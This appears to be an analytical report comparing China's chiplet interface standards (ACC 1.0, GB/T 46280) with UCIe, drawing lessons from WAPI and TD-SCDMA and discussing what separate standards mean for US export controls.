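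If one die sends data over 16 wires and another expects 64, for example, an adapter could regroup the bits. It could not correct for incompatible voltages, which is presumably why the project also includes a flexible physical layer. The project is still a plan, with no approved standard. But it suggests that at least some of the engineers behind the first Chinese standard want to connect the competing interfaces and are willing to do so in an American association.

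### ACC 1.0 and cheaper packaging

The second standard is the Advanced Cost-driven Chiplet Interface, or ACC. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, presented it for the China Chiplet League at a conference in Xi'an in February 2023, and the trade press reported on version 1.0 in March. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Core Technology, which has ties to Tsinghua, led the drafting.

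Reports differ on who else took part. eeNews Analog's *China forms its own chiplet standard amid isolation* (2023) describes the league's members as domestic suppliers of systems, circuit designs and packaging. Wang and colleagues, writing while the work was under way, also mention foreign suppliers of circuit designs.

ACC's backers wanted an interface that Chinese suppliers could package cheaply. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that the league hoped to coordinate China's packaging companies with Chinese makers of substrates, the layered boards that form the base of a package. The distributor's article gives the fullest explanation, though it reads like promotion and nobody seems to have checked its figures. It estimates that the advanced packaging UCIe uses could make up 60 to 70 percent or more of a chip's total cost. According to the article, China's conventional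 packaging was fairly mature in 2023, but its 2.5D packaging was still developing and the country imported an important substrate material.

ACC is a serial interface. It uses fewer wires than UCIe, a parallel interface that spreads data over many wires and sends a clock signal alongside them, but it sends more bits per second down each one. Suppose a die has to send 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, per second. At 32 gigabits per second per wire, it needs 250 wires. At 112 gigabits per second, the top speed that Wang and colleagues suggested for AI processors, it needs 72 signals. Fast serial links usually use a pair of wires for each signal, so the total is 144 wires. The reduction matters more on an ordinary package than on silicon, because an ordinary package has room for relatively few wires.

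A fast signal loses strength and shape as it crosses the package, and the circuits that restore it take up space, use power and add delay. The distributor's article therefore recommends ACC for work with a predictable flow of data, such as AI acceleration, where the chip can hide the delay by fetching data before it needs it. The article recommends ACC less strongly for processor cores that constantly check each other's cached data, because those requests are unpredictable.

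The article's comparison with UCIe is somewhat unfair because it presents UCIe as an interface for 2.5D and 3D packages, but UCIe has had a version for ordinary 2D packages since its first release. ACC's advantage was therefore smaller than its backers suggested.

The article also describes the two as compatible at 32 gigabits per second per wire, because UCIe stopped there in 2023 and ACC started there. Running at the same speed does not make two dies compatible, though. They also need the same voltages, method of timing and arrangement of data, and a serial link typically differs from a parallel one in all of these. The neat division has since disappeared too, because the UCIe Consortium added speeds of 48 and 64 gigatransfers per second in version 3.0 in August 2025. (On these links, one transfer carries one bit on each wire.)

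Tom's Hardware's *China Develops Domestic Chiplet Interface*, published when ACC came out, gave a political reason for the new standard. It said UCIe did not make much sense for Chinese companies because the US government might restrict exports of advanced chiplets. That risk is a good reason to avoid depending on American dies but a weaker reason to avoid UCIe, since two Chinese companies can use UCIe to connect their own dies. At least 28 Chinese companies had joined UCIe, according to its 2024 member list.

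### The five parts of GB/T 46280

GB/T 46280 has more official weight than the two earlier standards. China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards agency (SAC) issued it on 19 August 2025. The HiPi Alliance (Zhongguancun High-Performance Chip Interconnection Technology Alliance), a Beijing industry group, led the drafting under the national technical committee for integrated circuits, according to *HiPi Forum Unveils Milestone Chiplet Interconnection Standards* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

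The alliance promoted the standard at a forum in Beijing on 20 December 2025 that drew more than 600 people. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, was at the launch ceremony with CESI and China Mobile's research institute. SESEC describes those present as "drafting and implementing organizations" without saying which did which, so HiSilicon may have helped write the standard, may plan to use it, or both. Zhang Xin of SMIC called in a talk at the forum for manufacturers, designers and service companies to work together on a self-reliant chiplet industry. The talk was a general endorsement and did not commit SMIC to making dies with the interface. Both HiSilicon and SMIC are on the Entity List.

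The standard divides the interface into much the same layers as UCIe. Part 1 sets out the general principles, including the terms and overall architecture that the other parts rely on.

Part 2, SAMR and SAC's *GB/T 46280.2-2025 Specification for chiplet interconnection interface* (2025), covers the protocol layer. It defines a general packet format and explains how to carry three kinds of traffic. The first is AXI, a protocol from the British company Arm that many chips use internally to connect their circuit blocks. Part 2 gives rules for mapping AXI's separate read and write channels onto packets and for joining packets together. The second is HAI, an interface for access to high-bandwidth memory. The third is a company's own protocol. PCIe and CXL, the two established protocols that UCIe supports directly, appear in part 2's list of abbreviations but have no chapters.

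Part 3 covers the data link layer, which checks and resends blocks of data, as UCIe's adapter does. SAMR and SAC's *GB/T 46280.3-2025 Specification for chiplet inerconnection interface* (2025) also provides for error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the receiver repair a small error without a resend. The layer switches the link in and out of low-power states and can bind several channels into one wider link.

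Part 4 covers the physical layer for 2D packages. SAMR and SAC's *GB/T 46280.4-2025 Specification for chiplet interconnection interface* (2025) describes how the sending die distributes data over its wires in blocks, normally of 8 bits. In one example, a group has 38 working wires, so each round of blocks carries 304 bits. A group can also have a spare wire. If wire 5 fails, for example, the sending die moves wire 5's data to wire 6, wire 6's data to wire 7, and so on until the last wire's data moves to the spare. The receiving die makes the same shift at the same time. Designers can leave this feature out, or add more spares for products that have to be especially reliable.

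Part 4 also includes optional scrambling. If the data makes dozens of wires switch between 0 and 1 at once, the sudden change in current can disturb the power supply and cause interference. The sending die avoids this by combining the data with a pseudo-random sequence of bits, and the receiving die recovers the data by applying the same sequence.

Part 5 covers the physical layer for 2.5D packages. Designers can use the same protocol and link layers with either physical layer, so a company could move a product from 2D to 2.5D packaging without redesigning those layers. The standard has no part for 3D stacking, which UCIe has covered since August 2024. Wu Huaqiang, a vice-president of Tsinghua, told the Beijing forum that 3D chips were an important trend. He also presented the alliance's plan to write its own standards for testing, design and materials and then have them upgraded to national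 standards, so a 3D part may follow.

### What "recommended" means

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended national standard. Under China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, companies must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to use recommended ones. A Chinese chip designer can therefore lawfully build to UCIe instead of GB/T 46280.

A recommended standard can still become binding. A company has to meet it if it has promised to in a contract or publicly declared that its product conforms. Regulators can cite it in a binding rule, and state-owned buyers can require it in a tender. China Mobile would be an obvious candidate to do so, since it is state-owned, buys large numbers of AI servers and its research institute attended the launch. Such a requirement would probably do more to get the standard adopted than its place in the national series.

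China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, entitles companies in China with foreign owners to take part equally in standard-setting, so Intel's Chinese subsidiary could ask to help revise GB/T 46280. This right may matter less in practice when a domestic alliance prepares the text before the formal procedure begins. SESEC names no foreign company among those at the ceremony, though some may still have contributed. An American company's subsidiary would also have to follow the EAR when discussing unpublished technology with HiSilicon.

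### Comparison with UCIe

The table's UCIe 2.0 figures come from a 2024 presentation by the UCIe Consortium, which describes some of them as targets. A dash means that public summaries of the Chinese standards do not give the figure. The free English previews of GB/T 46280 end before its electrical values, and eeNews Analog said in 2023 that reports of ACC gave no technical details.

| | UCIe 2.0 in 2D packages | UCIe 2.0 in 2.5D packages | ACC 1.0 | GB/T 46280 |
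|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate per wire | 4 to 32 GT/s | 4 to 32 GT/s | 32 Gbit/s and above | – |
| Reach | Under 25 mm | Under 2 mm | – | – |
| Bump pitch | 100 to 130 µm | 25 to 55 µm | – | – |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge | 28 to 224 GB/s | 165 to 1,317 GB/s | – | – |
| Energy per bit | 0.5 pJ | 0.25 pJ | – | – |
| Protocols | PCIe, CXL, streaming | PCIe, CXL, streaming | CXL, AXI, custom (automotive draft) | AXI, HAI, custom |

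The gaps make it impossible to say whether the Chinese standards are faster or slower than UCIe on paper. They matter less than they might seem to, because UCIe's own two columns differ so much.

UCIe has also advanced since 2024. Version 3.0 doubled the top data rate to 64 GT/s. The UCIe Consortium says version 4.0, announced in November 2026, reaches about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre of die edge, which is nearly twice the best figure in the table. It also says version 4.0 is 30 to 80 percent more energy-efficient at 64 GT/s, which would cut the energy per bit by about 23 to 44 percent. SAMR and SAC issued the Chinese national standard two weeks after UCIe 3.0 came out, and it had been in force for about eight months when UCIe 4.0 appeared, so it has competed with a newer UCIe almost from the start.

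### How much die edge 4 terabytes per second needs

Side-by-side dies exchange data across their edges, so the length of edge a link occupies often limits a design. Two processor dies might have to exchange 4 terabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions.

At UCIe 2.0's top speed, a 2D package carries 224 gigabytes per second per millimetre of edge, so a link of 4,000 gigabytes per second needs about 18 millimetres. A 2.5D package carries 1,317 gigabytes per second per millimetre, so the same link needs only about 3 millimetres.

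Both versions run at 32 GT/s, so the difference comes from the number of wires that fit. UCIe groups wires into clusters, which in a 2.5D package have 64 data wires in each direction. These carry 64 × 2 × 32 gigabits per second, or 512 gigabytes per second, and occupy about 0.39 millimetres of edge, based on the density figure. A 2D cluster has 16 wires in each direction, carries 128 gigabytes per second and occupies about 0.57 millimetres. 2.5D packaging therefore fits four times as many wires into about two-thirds of the space.

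The two links differ less in power. At four terabytes (32 trillion bits) per second, the 2D link uses 16 watts at 0.5 picojoules per bit, and the 2.5D link uses 8 watts at 0.25 picojoules per bit. Large AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts, so a designer could easily accept the extra 8 watts.

The extra 15 millimetres of edge is harder to provide. The reticle limit keeps a die's long side to about 33 millimetres, and the 2D link would take up more than half of that. The designer also needs edge for memory and links to other packages.

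The 2D link also fits only if its circuits run at full speed. At 16 GT/s, half the maximum, it would need about 36 millimetres, which is longer than the side of the die. The Chinese company VeriSilicon sells a UCIe circuit design that runs at up to 24 GT/s, according to its *Die-to-Die (D2D) Interface for Chiplet Application*. If that design reached UCIe's density target for a 2D package at its top speed, the link would need about 24 millimetres. In a 2.5D package, the link would need only 6 millimetres even at 16 GT/s.

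A company's access to good packaging probably affects the bandwidth between its dies far more than its choice of standard does. In 2025, a test chip from Global Unichip Corp., a Taiwanese chip design company, achieved 10 terabits (1,250 gigabytes) per second per millimetre, close to UCIe's best 2.5D figure. The chip used TSMC's advanced N3P manufacturing process and CoWoS packaging. A Chinese designer could follow the same specification exactly and get much less bandwidth with an older process and ordinary packaging.

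The same limit applies to GB/T 46280. Part 5 specifies how to arrange signals in a 2.5D package, but somebody still has to make the package. ACC tries to reduce the need for fine packaging by making each wire faster, which requires better circuits. According to the distributor's article, overseas companies held the core technology for high-speed interfaces in 2023, so ACC may have replaced a dependence on fine packaging with a dependence on overseas interface technology.

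### How separate the standards are

GB/T 46280 and UCIe seem to differ most in the physical layer. Part 4 of GB/T 46280 gives an example of a 38-wire group, though the standard may allow other widths, while UCIe's 2D clusters have 16 data wires in each direction. A receiver designed for 16 could not reassemble data sent over 38. Unless the HiPi Alliance matched UCIe's signals and bump layout, a die built to one standard will not connect directly to a die built to the other.

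Higher up, the differences are smaller, and a recent test standard shows how Chinese engineers combine the two. *人工智能芯片 面向芯粒的卡间互联接口测试方法* (T/CCIASC 055-2026) sets out tests for the link between an AI accelerator die and the communication die that connects it to other cards. Both dies sit in the same package. The China Computer Industry Association (CCIASC) published the standard on 27 February 2026, two days before GB/T 46280 took effect.

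The document takes definitions from part 1 of GB/T 46280, including its definition of "interconnection". But its list of indispensable references omits GB/T 46280 and includes version 2.0 of the UCIe specification, which engineers need to carry out the tests.

The tests follow UCIe closely. The accelerator die sends data in AXI form. A circuit packs it into UCIe's blocks and passes it through the layers to the communication die, which unpacks it and converts it into a private format for the network. The tester checks that the data arrives intact at each of UCIe 2.0's six speeds from 4 to 32 GT/s, with 64 wires in advanced packages and 16 in standard ones. Other tests deliberately corrupt the checksums, push the link into an error state and restart it, or check that a spare wire takes over from a broken one. The last tests measure how quickly two cards can combine their results, which they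 must do constantly when training a model together.

Sixteen organisations drafted the document, including the Chinese AI accelerator designers Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Hygon, and the network equipment maker H3C. Biren and Hygon are on the Entity List. Of the 16, only UniVista and Akrostar appear on UCIe's 2024 member list. The accelerator companies therefore seem to be planning around UCIe from outside the consortium, whose policies give them no patent protection as non-members. Some may have joined since 2024.

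CESI, China's main standards institute for electronics, is another of the drafters. It also took part in the launch of GB/T 46280 and the revision of the 2022 group standard, so it is evidently willing to support a domestic interface and write tests for the foreign one.

This is one document, and it describes how to test a link. It does not describe a product that anyone sells. The companion standard that defines the link had no number yet when the association published the tests. Still, the document is better evidence of engineers' intentions than speeches at a launch event, because few companies would do the tedious work of writing 20 pages of tests for an interface they meant to avoid.

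Other projects overlap in similar ways. CESA's *中国电子工业标准化技术协会 2025 年第三批团体标准项目汇总表* (2025) lists a planned standard on interconnect chiplets for AI accelerators. China Mobile's research institute leads it with Kiwimoore (a UCIe member), Inspur (a server maker) and ZTE (whose subsidiary Sanechips is also in UCIe). The document also lists a project on memory devices that use CXL, the American consortium's link. A draft version of ACC for cars can carry CXL 3.0 as well as AXI, according to jia.je's *Chiplet 接口*, an engineer's notes on chiplet interfaces.

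Official policy does not seem to require separation either. In June 2024, Cai Yimao told 中国电子报, a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, that making standards compatible would be a priority for the national committee on integrated circuits. The committee later oversaw GB/T 46280. Cai was talking about standards for different stages of chip production, so his remark was not a promise of compatibility with UCIe.

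AXI makes it easier to switch between GB/T 46280 and UCIe. GB/T 46280 carries AXI directly, and the test standard describes how to carry it over UCIe. A designer whose accelerator uses AXI internally could keep most of the design and replace only the link and physical layers, perhaps by licensing them from a supplier. Several Chinese suppliers could presumably offer these layers for both interfaces, much as they already offer designs for different manufacturing processes.

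The choice is much harder to change once a factory has made the die, because the bumps and circuits are fixed. A company that wanted to serve both markets could put both interfaces on one die, but both would need space along its edge. If GB/T 46280 needs about as much room as UCIe, two full-speed links of 4 terabytes per second in a 2D package would together take up about 36 millimetres of edge. The company could instead make two versions of the die and pay for two sets of manufacturing masks. Large companies might accept that cost for an important product, while a start-up would probably pick one interface.

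### Chips and private links

No company appears to have announced a shipped chip that uses GB/T 46280 or ACC. This means little so far for GB/T 46280, the national standard, because it has been in force for nine months and a complex chip often takes two years or more to design and manufacture. The lack of announcements is more significant for ACC, which is nearly four years old and whose backers promised products "in the near future". However, some products may have gone unnoticed, because companies do not always reveal which interface joins the dies in a package.

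UCIe has more circuit designs on sale, such as VeriSilicon's, and more test chips, such as GUC's. These do not prove that companies are buying dies from one another and combining them, which is the purpose of a common standard.

Chinese companies are building chips from several dies. In *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, Mujtaba (2026) reported in July that the Chinese company DFSX was developing a "3.5D" package, which combines stacked dies with dies placed side by side. But such a package can use a private link, so it is not evidence that a shared standard has been widely adopted.

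In 2014, Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, and TSMC built what Wang and colleagues call the first true chiplet product. It put a main processor and an accelerator in one package and connected them with PCIe, then the usual link between a computer's processor and its expansion cards. Huawei's more recent Ascend 910C accelerator joins two processor dies. Because Huawei designs both, it can use a private link, as Nvidia does in Blackwell, and change it without a standards committee's approval.

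A private link has practical advantages over a standard one because the designer can leave out features the product does not need and tune the circuits to a single manufacturing process. Wang and colleagues note that AMD and Nvidia succeeded with private protocols first because each controlled both the chiplets and the products that used them. According to the distributor's article, large companies in China and abroad had such links in 2023 but did not license them to outsiders. ACC's backers hoped to fill that gap with attractively priced licences.

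Huawei does join Chinese standards projects when it needs equipment from many suppliers. In July 2026, it and more than 20 other companies and research bodies launched a common specification for near-packaged optics (Li, 2026, *Huawei joins China Mobile, Baidu to build China's first NPO optical interconnect*). These optical components sit close to a processor's package and link it to the other processors in a large cluster. No single company makes everything in such a cluster, so a shared specification saves Huawei money. Huawei would have a similar reason to adopt GB/T 46280 inside its own packages only if it started buying chiplets from other companies or selling its own to them.

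## Two earlier splits: WAPI and TD-SCDMA

GB/T 46280 is too new to show what happens when China backs its own version of a global standard, but the outcomes of two older Chinese standards are known. WAPI was a security standard for wireless networks, which the government tried to make compulsory in 2003. TD-SCDMA was a third-generation (3G) mobile standard, and China Mobile began running a national network on it in 2009. Neither displaced its foreign rivals, though courts were still ordering companies to pay for WAPI patents almost 20 years after the 2003 attempt.

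### How WAPI differed from Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi products follow IEEE's 802.11 family of standards. Their first security scheme, WEP, used a 40-bit key that everyone on a network shared, and attackers could easily break it, as Gao (2008) explains in *WAPI*. In 2001, China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group to write a stronger one, with members including Huawei and Lenovo. IEEE was working on its own replacement, 802.11i.

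A wireless security standard specifies how a network checks who is joining and encrypts what they send. Under WAPI, a central server verifies both the laptop and the access point, the box that connects the laptop to the network. The laptop and access point then encrypt their data with a Chinese cipher. 802.11i uses AES, a published cipher. Both standards could use the same radio signals, so one device could in principle support both.

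Gao considers WAPI the more advanced technology because it used elliptic-curve cryptography, while AES is a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same key. The comparison is a little misleading, since WAPI also encrypted data with a symmetric cipher. Outsiders could not judge that cipher's strength because the Chinese government kept it secret.

### The 2003 mandate

On 26 November 2003, Chinese regulators banned the production, import and sale of wireless network equipment that did not comply with WAPI. The ban was due to start on 1 December, but foreign companies had until 1 June 2004 to comply. Only 11 Chinese companies could use the secret cipher, so a foreign manufacturer had to make a deal with one of them, often a competitor. The Chinese company had no duty to offer a reasonable price and might learn confidential details of the foreign product.

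Foreign companies resisted. The chairman of the Wi-Fi Alliance threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China, and Intel announced on 5 April 2004 that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. The same day, the Chinese computer maker Founder received the first WAPI product certificate. But Gao cites two ministry officials who said that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and were too expensive to produce, which left China without a product that could replace Wi-Fi two months before the deadline.

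In March, the US secretaries of commerce and state and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers, objecting to the use of a standard as a trade barrier. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require members to base compulsory technical rules on international standards where they exist, and 802.11 was already an international standard. On 21 April, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely. It also promised to stay neutral between 3G technologies, as Mark (2004) reported in *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*.

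In return, the United States promised to ease export restrictions on some high-technology products and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the WTO. China won a concession on export controls, at least on paper, partly by dropping the WAPI rule, which its own industry was not ready to meet. The talks covered seven issues, so it is hard to say how much of the concession was for WAPI.

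### The ISO vote and the phones

China next asked ISO to adopt WAPI as an international standard, which would have made a mandate easier to defend at the WTO. WAPI lost heavily in the vote that ended in March 2006. According to Gao, 8 of 30 countries supported WAPI and 24 of 31 supported 802.11i. InformationWeek gave different shares, 22 and 86 percent, perhaps because abstentions or classes of member were treated differently.

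Some members objected that a fairly closed group had developed WAPI and that, without details of the cipher, they could not rule out a back door. China had declassified the cipher only that January. China also had complaints, because the United States had denied visas to three of its five experts before a meeting in 2004 and IEEE had lobbied hard during the vote. China applied again in 2009 but withdrew the application two years later.

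Chinese organisations have since found an easier way to take part in the same ISO subcommittee. In November 2026, the subcommittee gave its highest liaison status to a Chinese-founded alliance that writes performance standards and tests for wireless networks, China News Service reported. The alliance can now submit mature proposals through a fast-track procedure.

WAPI lasted longer in phones than in the laptops and access points the mandate had targeted. For years, China approved no phones that could connect to wireless local networks, so manufacturers had to disable Wi-Fi in the models they sold there. In 2009, the ministry began approving phones with Wi-Fi, but only if they also supported WAPI. Its officials told American diplomats that no published rule contained this requirement, according to *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), a US statement that the WTO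 circulated.

Phone owners seem to have kept using Wi-Fi and largely ignored WAPI, but manufacturers still had to pay for it. In 2010, Apple licensed 51 patents and patent applications from Iwncomm, the Chinese company behind WAPI, but the two later disagreed about royalties for devices sold from 2015. A Chinese court awarded Iwncomm 142.8 million yuan (about $21 million) for one patent, and the Supreme People's Court upheld the sum in December 2022, according to Yiu's *China: Iwncomm v Apple*.

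The award was 3 yuan for each of about 47.6 million phones and computers. The lower court had started from a royalty of 1 yuan and tripled it, partly because it blamed Apple for the failed negotiations. Sony had lost a case over the same patent in 2018. Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing High Court upholds China’s first-ever SEP injunction in Iwncomm v. Sony* reports that Sony had to pay about 9 million yuan and was also subject to an injunction. The approval rule had made a little-used standard profitable by putting it in millions of phones.

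### TD-SCDMA and China Mobile

*From 2G TO 3G* explains that the two main foreign 3G standards, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, mostly used one frequency band for sending and another for receiving. TD-SCDMA used a single band and switched rapidly between sending and receiving, so an operator did not need a pair of bands and could give more of the time to downloads. But TD-SCDMA needed its own base stations and phone chips, whereas WAPI could use the same radio as Wi-Fi.

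Operators in South Korea and Japan launched 3G services in 2000 and 2001. China did not license 3G until 2009. According to Breznitz and Murphree in *Shaking Grounds*, this was partly because the government wanted to give Datang, the main Chinese developer of TD-SCDMA, time to finish testing it. The government then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and the foreign standards to its two competitors. China Mobile had wanted W-CDMA, an analyst said in a 2011 article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication.

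| | China Mobile | China Unicom | China Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G standard | TD-SCDMA | W-CDMA | CDMA2000 |
| All subscribers | Just over 600 million | 174.5 million | 100 million |
| 3G subscribers | About 27 million | 18.5 million | 16.4 million |
| Share of subscribers on 3G | About 4.5% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Smartphone models available | About 60 | 200 | 100 |

China Mobile had the most 3G customers, but it had moved a much smaller share of its subscribers to 3G than its competitors had. Its total of 27 million 3G customers also overstated its progress, since an analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated that about 40 percent of them were on cheap packages that used the 3G network in place of a fixed telephone line. Credit Suisse found that China Unicom's data service was four to six times as fast as China Mobile's in the afternoon peak.

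The shortage of phones was harder to fix than the speed. China Daily (2009) reported that the big foreign manufacturers were waiting to see whether TD-SCDMA would succeed, because no operator outside China had deployed it commercially. Customers had little reason to choose a network with so few phones. Manufacturers could build phones that supported TD-SCDMA alongside other standards, but they had to expect enough sales to justify the work. Apple did not sell an iPhone for China Mobile's network until January 2014, when the operator was already moving to 4G.

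Nomura Securities estimated that the network was likely to have cost more than 188 billion yuan by the end of that year, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). Phone promotions and marketing brought the total to about 200 billion yuan, or $32 billion. This overstates the cost of choosing TD-SCDMA, since China Mobile would have had to build a 3G network anyway and could presumably reuse many of the sites. But it also leaves out the customers China Mobile lost to competitors and the years all of China's operators spent waiting for licences.

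China returned to a shared standard with 4G. That standard, LTE, has a version that uses paired bands and a single-band version, TD-LTE, which China Mobile helped develop. The two are similar enough that one phone chip can readily support both. Operators outside China were already backing TD-LTE in 2011, though none had ever backed TD-SCDMA. An investment analyst told Weinland that 4G would, in effect, be China Mobile's 3G, the mobile data service with which it could finally compete. China Mobile stopped expanding its TD-SCDMA network in 2014, about five years after launching it, and RCR Wireless News published an obituary, *RIP*.

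### Costly failure or useful training

*TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) calls TD-SCDMA a failure and blames poor coordination among suppliers of a technology the government had strongly directed. Breznitz and Murphree, who did more than 60 interviews on Chinese standards in 2012, came to a similar view. One person told them that even the officials who had pushed TD-SCDMA now saw it as a huge waste of time and resources.

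TD-SCDMA was also less Chinese than its reputation suggests. Nokia, Ericsson and Siemens together supplied 66 percent of its patents and Datang 9 percent, according to figures that Breznitz and Murphree cite. The TD-SCDMA Industry Alliance, which promoted the standard, claimed in 2007 that its own members held most of the basic patents. The alliance had an interest in saying so, but the two sides may also have counted different patents as essential.

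Defenders of TD-SCDMA argue that it taught Chinese companies to develop a whole mobile system, from phone chips to base stations, and that they used this experience in 4G. Shine's *China to build world's largest 3G network* reported that in 2010 a vice-minister called it "a mature technology" because operators, chip designers and equipment makers all supported it. The speeds and choice of phones available the following year make that description hard to accept. The success of TD-LTE is better evidence for the defenders' argument, because foreign operators chose it freely.

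Chinese companies probably learned a great deal from TD-SCDMA, but that doesn't mean they needed a national network to learn it. Huawei and ZTE were also gaining experience by selling equipment for international standards abroad, and the other companies might have learned much of what they needed for 4G from a smaller trial. China Mobile seems to have paid far too much for the skills these companies gained.

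A separate standard can also save money for companies that never use it. Foreign patent holders have cut their royalties in advance to stop a Chinese alternative from catching on, according to *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* (2013), a summary by a US congressional commission (the USCC) of a report Breznitz and Murphree wrote for it.

Video compression shows how large the difference could be. Licences for MPEG-2, the older international standard, cost $2.50 per device. Licences for China's AVS standard cost 1 yuan (about 12 cents), and those for MPEG-4, the next international standard, cost 15 cents. China's broadcasting regulator chose MPEG-4 over AVS, but manufacturers still paid far less than before. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to AVS. If TD-SCDMA also lowered 3G royalties, that saving should be subtracted from its 200 billion yuan cost.

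### How far this applies to chiplets

Breznitz and Murphree identify fewer than 30 Chinese standards efforts since the mid-1990s that had attracted foreign attention, and almost none had succeeded in the market. But they warn against treating WAPI as typical, because it was the only one with a clear government mandate, no foreign participation and a ban on the foreign alternative. GB/T 46280, by contrast, is a recommended standard, and anyone can read it.

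The analogy is weaker still because a mobile standard becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, which is a strong network effect. A TD-SCDMA phone could not use W-CDMA networks abroad unless it also supported W-CDMA, and China Mobile could not succeed until many phone manufacturers and millions of customers had adopted TD-SCDMA.

A die-to-die link only has to work inside one package, and a single company can choose both ends of it. The buyer of the finished accelerator connects it to a server through PCIe or another ordinary link and does not need to know how its dies communicate. A Chinese designer could adopt GB/T 46280 for one product without persuading anyone else to use it, so a split between chiplet standards could last much longer than TD-SCDMA and cost much less.

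The market for ready-made dies is still small, but network effects would return if companies began buying them from one another. Suppliers would want to design for the interface with the most customers, and customers would want the one with the most suppliers, much as with phones and networks in 2011.

Supporting both standards would also be harder for a die than it was for a phone. WAPI could share Wi-Fi's radio, which helps explain why manufacturers tolerated it for so long, but a second die-to-die interface would need its own space along the die's edge.

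But chip companies could switch standards sooner than China Mobile, which had to wait for a new generation of networks and phones, because a chip designer can choose again with each new die. This also gives Chinese companies a more credible threat in royalty negotiations than they had with WAPI in 2004. A designer unhappy with the price of UCIe patents could switch its next product to GB/T 46280 without waiting for the rest of the industry.

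The payments could also go the other way, as they did with WAPI. If Chinese regulators or state-owned buyers required GB/T 46280, foreign companies selling dies in China might have to support it and pay the Chinese owners of any essential patents, even if their customers preferred UCIe.

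## What separate standards would do to export controls

Separate standards might strengthen export controls, because a Chinese firm has less use for a foreign die that it cannot connect to its own. The same could hold for the circuit designs, software and testing that suppliers offer for a shared interface. *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), by Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, describes US policy as using several chokepoints together: AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment and the components inside that equipment. Allen was not writing about die-to-die interfaces, but an incompatible interface looks like another chokepoint that does not need export officers to enforce it.

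The argument is weaker than it looks, because licences and factories already decide most of what a restricted firm can get.

### Dies, circuit designs, software and tests

An American company selling a networking die with a UCIe link needs a licence to supply a listed firm whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR, and it would need one whichever interface the die used. It also needs a licence to sell an advanced AI processor to any customer in China. Separate standards would therefore mostly hinder sales of ordinary dies to unlisted Chinese companies, which BIS has chosen to allow.

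Separate standards would help export controls if an unlisted buyer passed bare dies on to a listed firm. But a smuggled bare die is hard to use. The recipient needs to know where every bump goes, how to power and start the die, and whether it worked before it left the factory. A finished accelerator is far easier to use and can sometimes be bought legally. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

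Chinese accelerator designers probably need stacks of high-bandwidth memory more than any other foreign dies. These stacks use JEDEC's interface, so a split between UCIe and GB/T 46280 would not affect them.

The interface matters more for circuit designs. Synopsys and Cadence would have little reason to design GB/T 46280 circuits if only Chinese companies wanted them, so an unlisted Chinese designer would lose two experienced suppliers. However, engineers design these circuits for a particular factory's process. A UCIe circuit for TSMC's 5-nanometre process is of little use to a company that has to manufacture at SMIC and would need a different version. A company's access to factories therefore determines which foreign designs are worth buying.

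Most design software does not depend on the interface. Engineers use the same tools to arrange transistors and check timing in a UCIe die as in a GB/T 46280 die, and only some models and test suites are specific to one standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also restrict the tools directly, as it did in May 2025, when it told the main American suppliers to stop selling design software to China without a licence. It lifted the requirement about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. Its earlier rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also dealt with software keys, which unlock or renew a tool a customer already has.

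Testing is similar. A foreign laboratory could not use a UCIe golden die, a reference part for testing, to check a GB/T 46280 link, so Chinese companies would have to build their own. That would be a nuisance, but Chinese accelerator designers have already helped write a 20-page set of UCIe tests for use in China. Finding bad dies before assembly takes the same expensive equipment under either standard.

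### Duties on chip factories and packagers

A better-documented way for a restricted firm to get foreign-made dies is to order its own design from a foreign factory under another company's name. In 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, although TSMC could not lawfully supply Huawei. TSMC had made the dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any link with Huawei. Allen wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of them. Huawei had designed these dies to work with its other dies, so an incompatible public standard would not have stopped it.

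BIS responded in January 2025 by changing what factories must assume about their customers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, BIS said that factories and packagers struggled to judge what a customer's chip could do and where it would end up. The problem is worse with chiplets, because a factory may see only one of the dies that will share a package.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, under the 2025 rule, a factory or packager must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or uses a non-planar transistor. The company then needs a licence wherever controlled chips need one, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways. The first is to show that BIS has approved the chip's designer or that the rule otherwise authorises it. The second is for the factory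 to package the chip itself outside China and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third is for a packaging company on BIS's approved list to package the chip and confirm the same.

That transistor count covers the whole package, so a 40-billion-transistor chip split into two dies of 20 billion is still over the limit, even though each die is below it. The total is the same whether the dies communicate through UCIe, GB/T 46280 or a private link.

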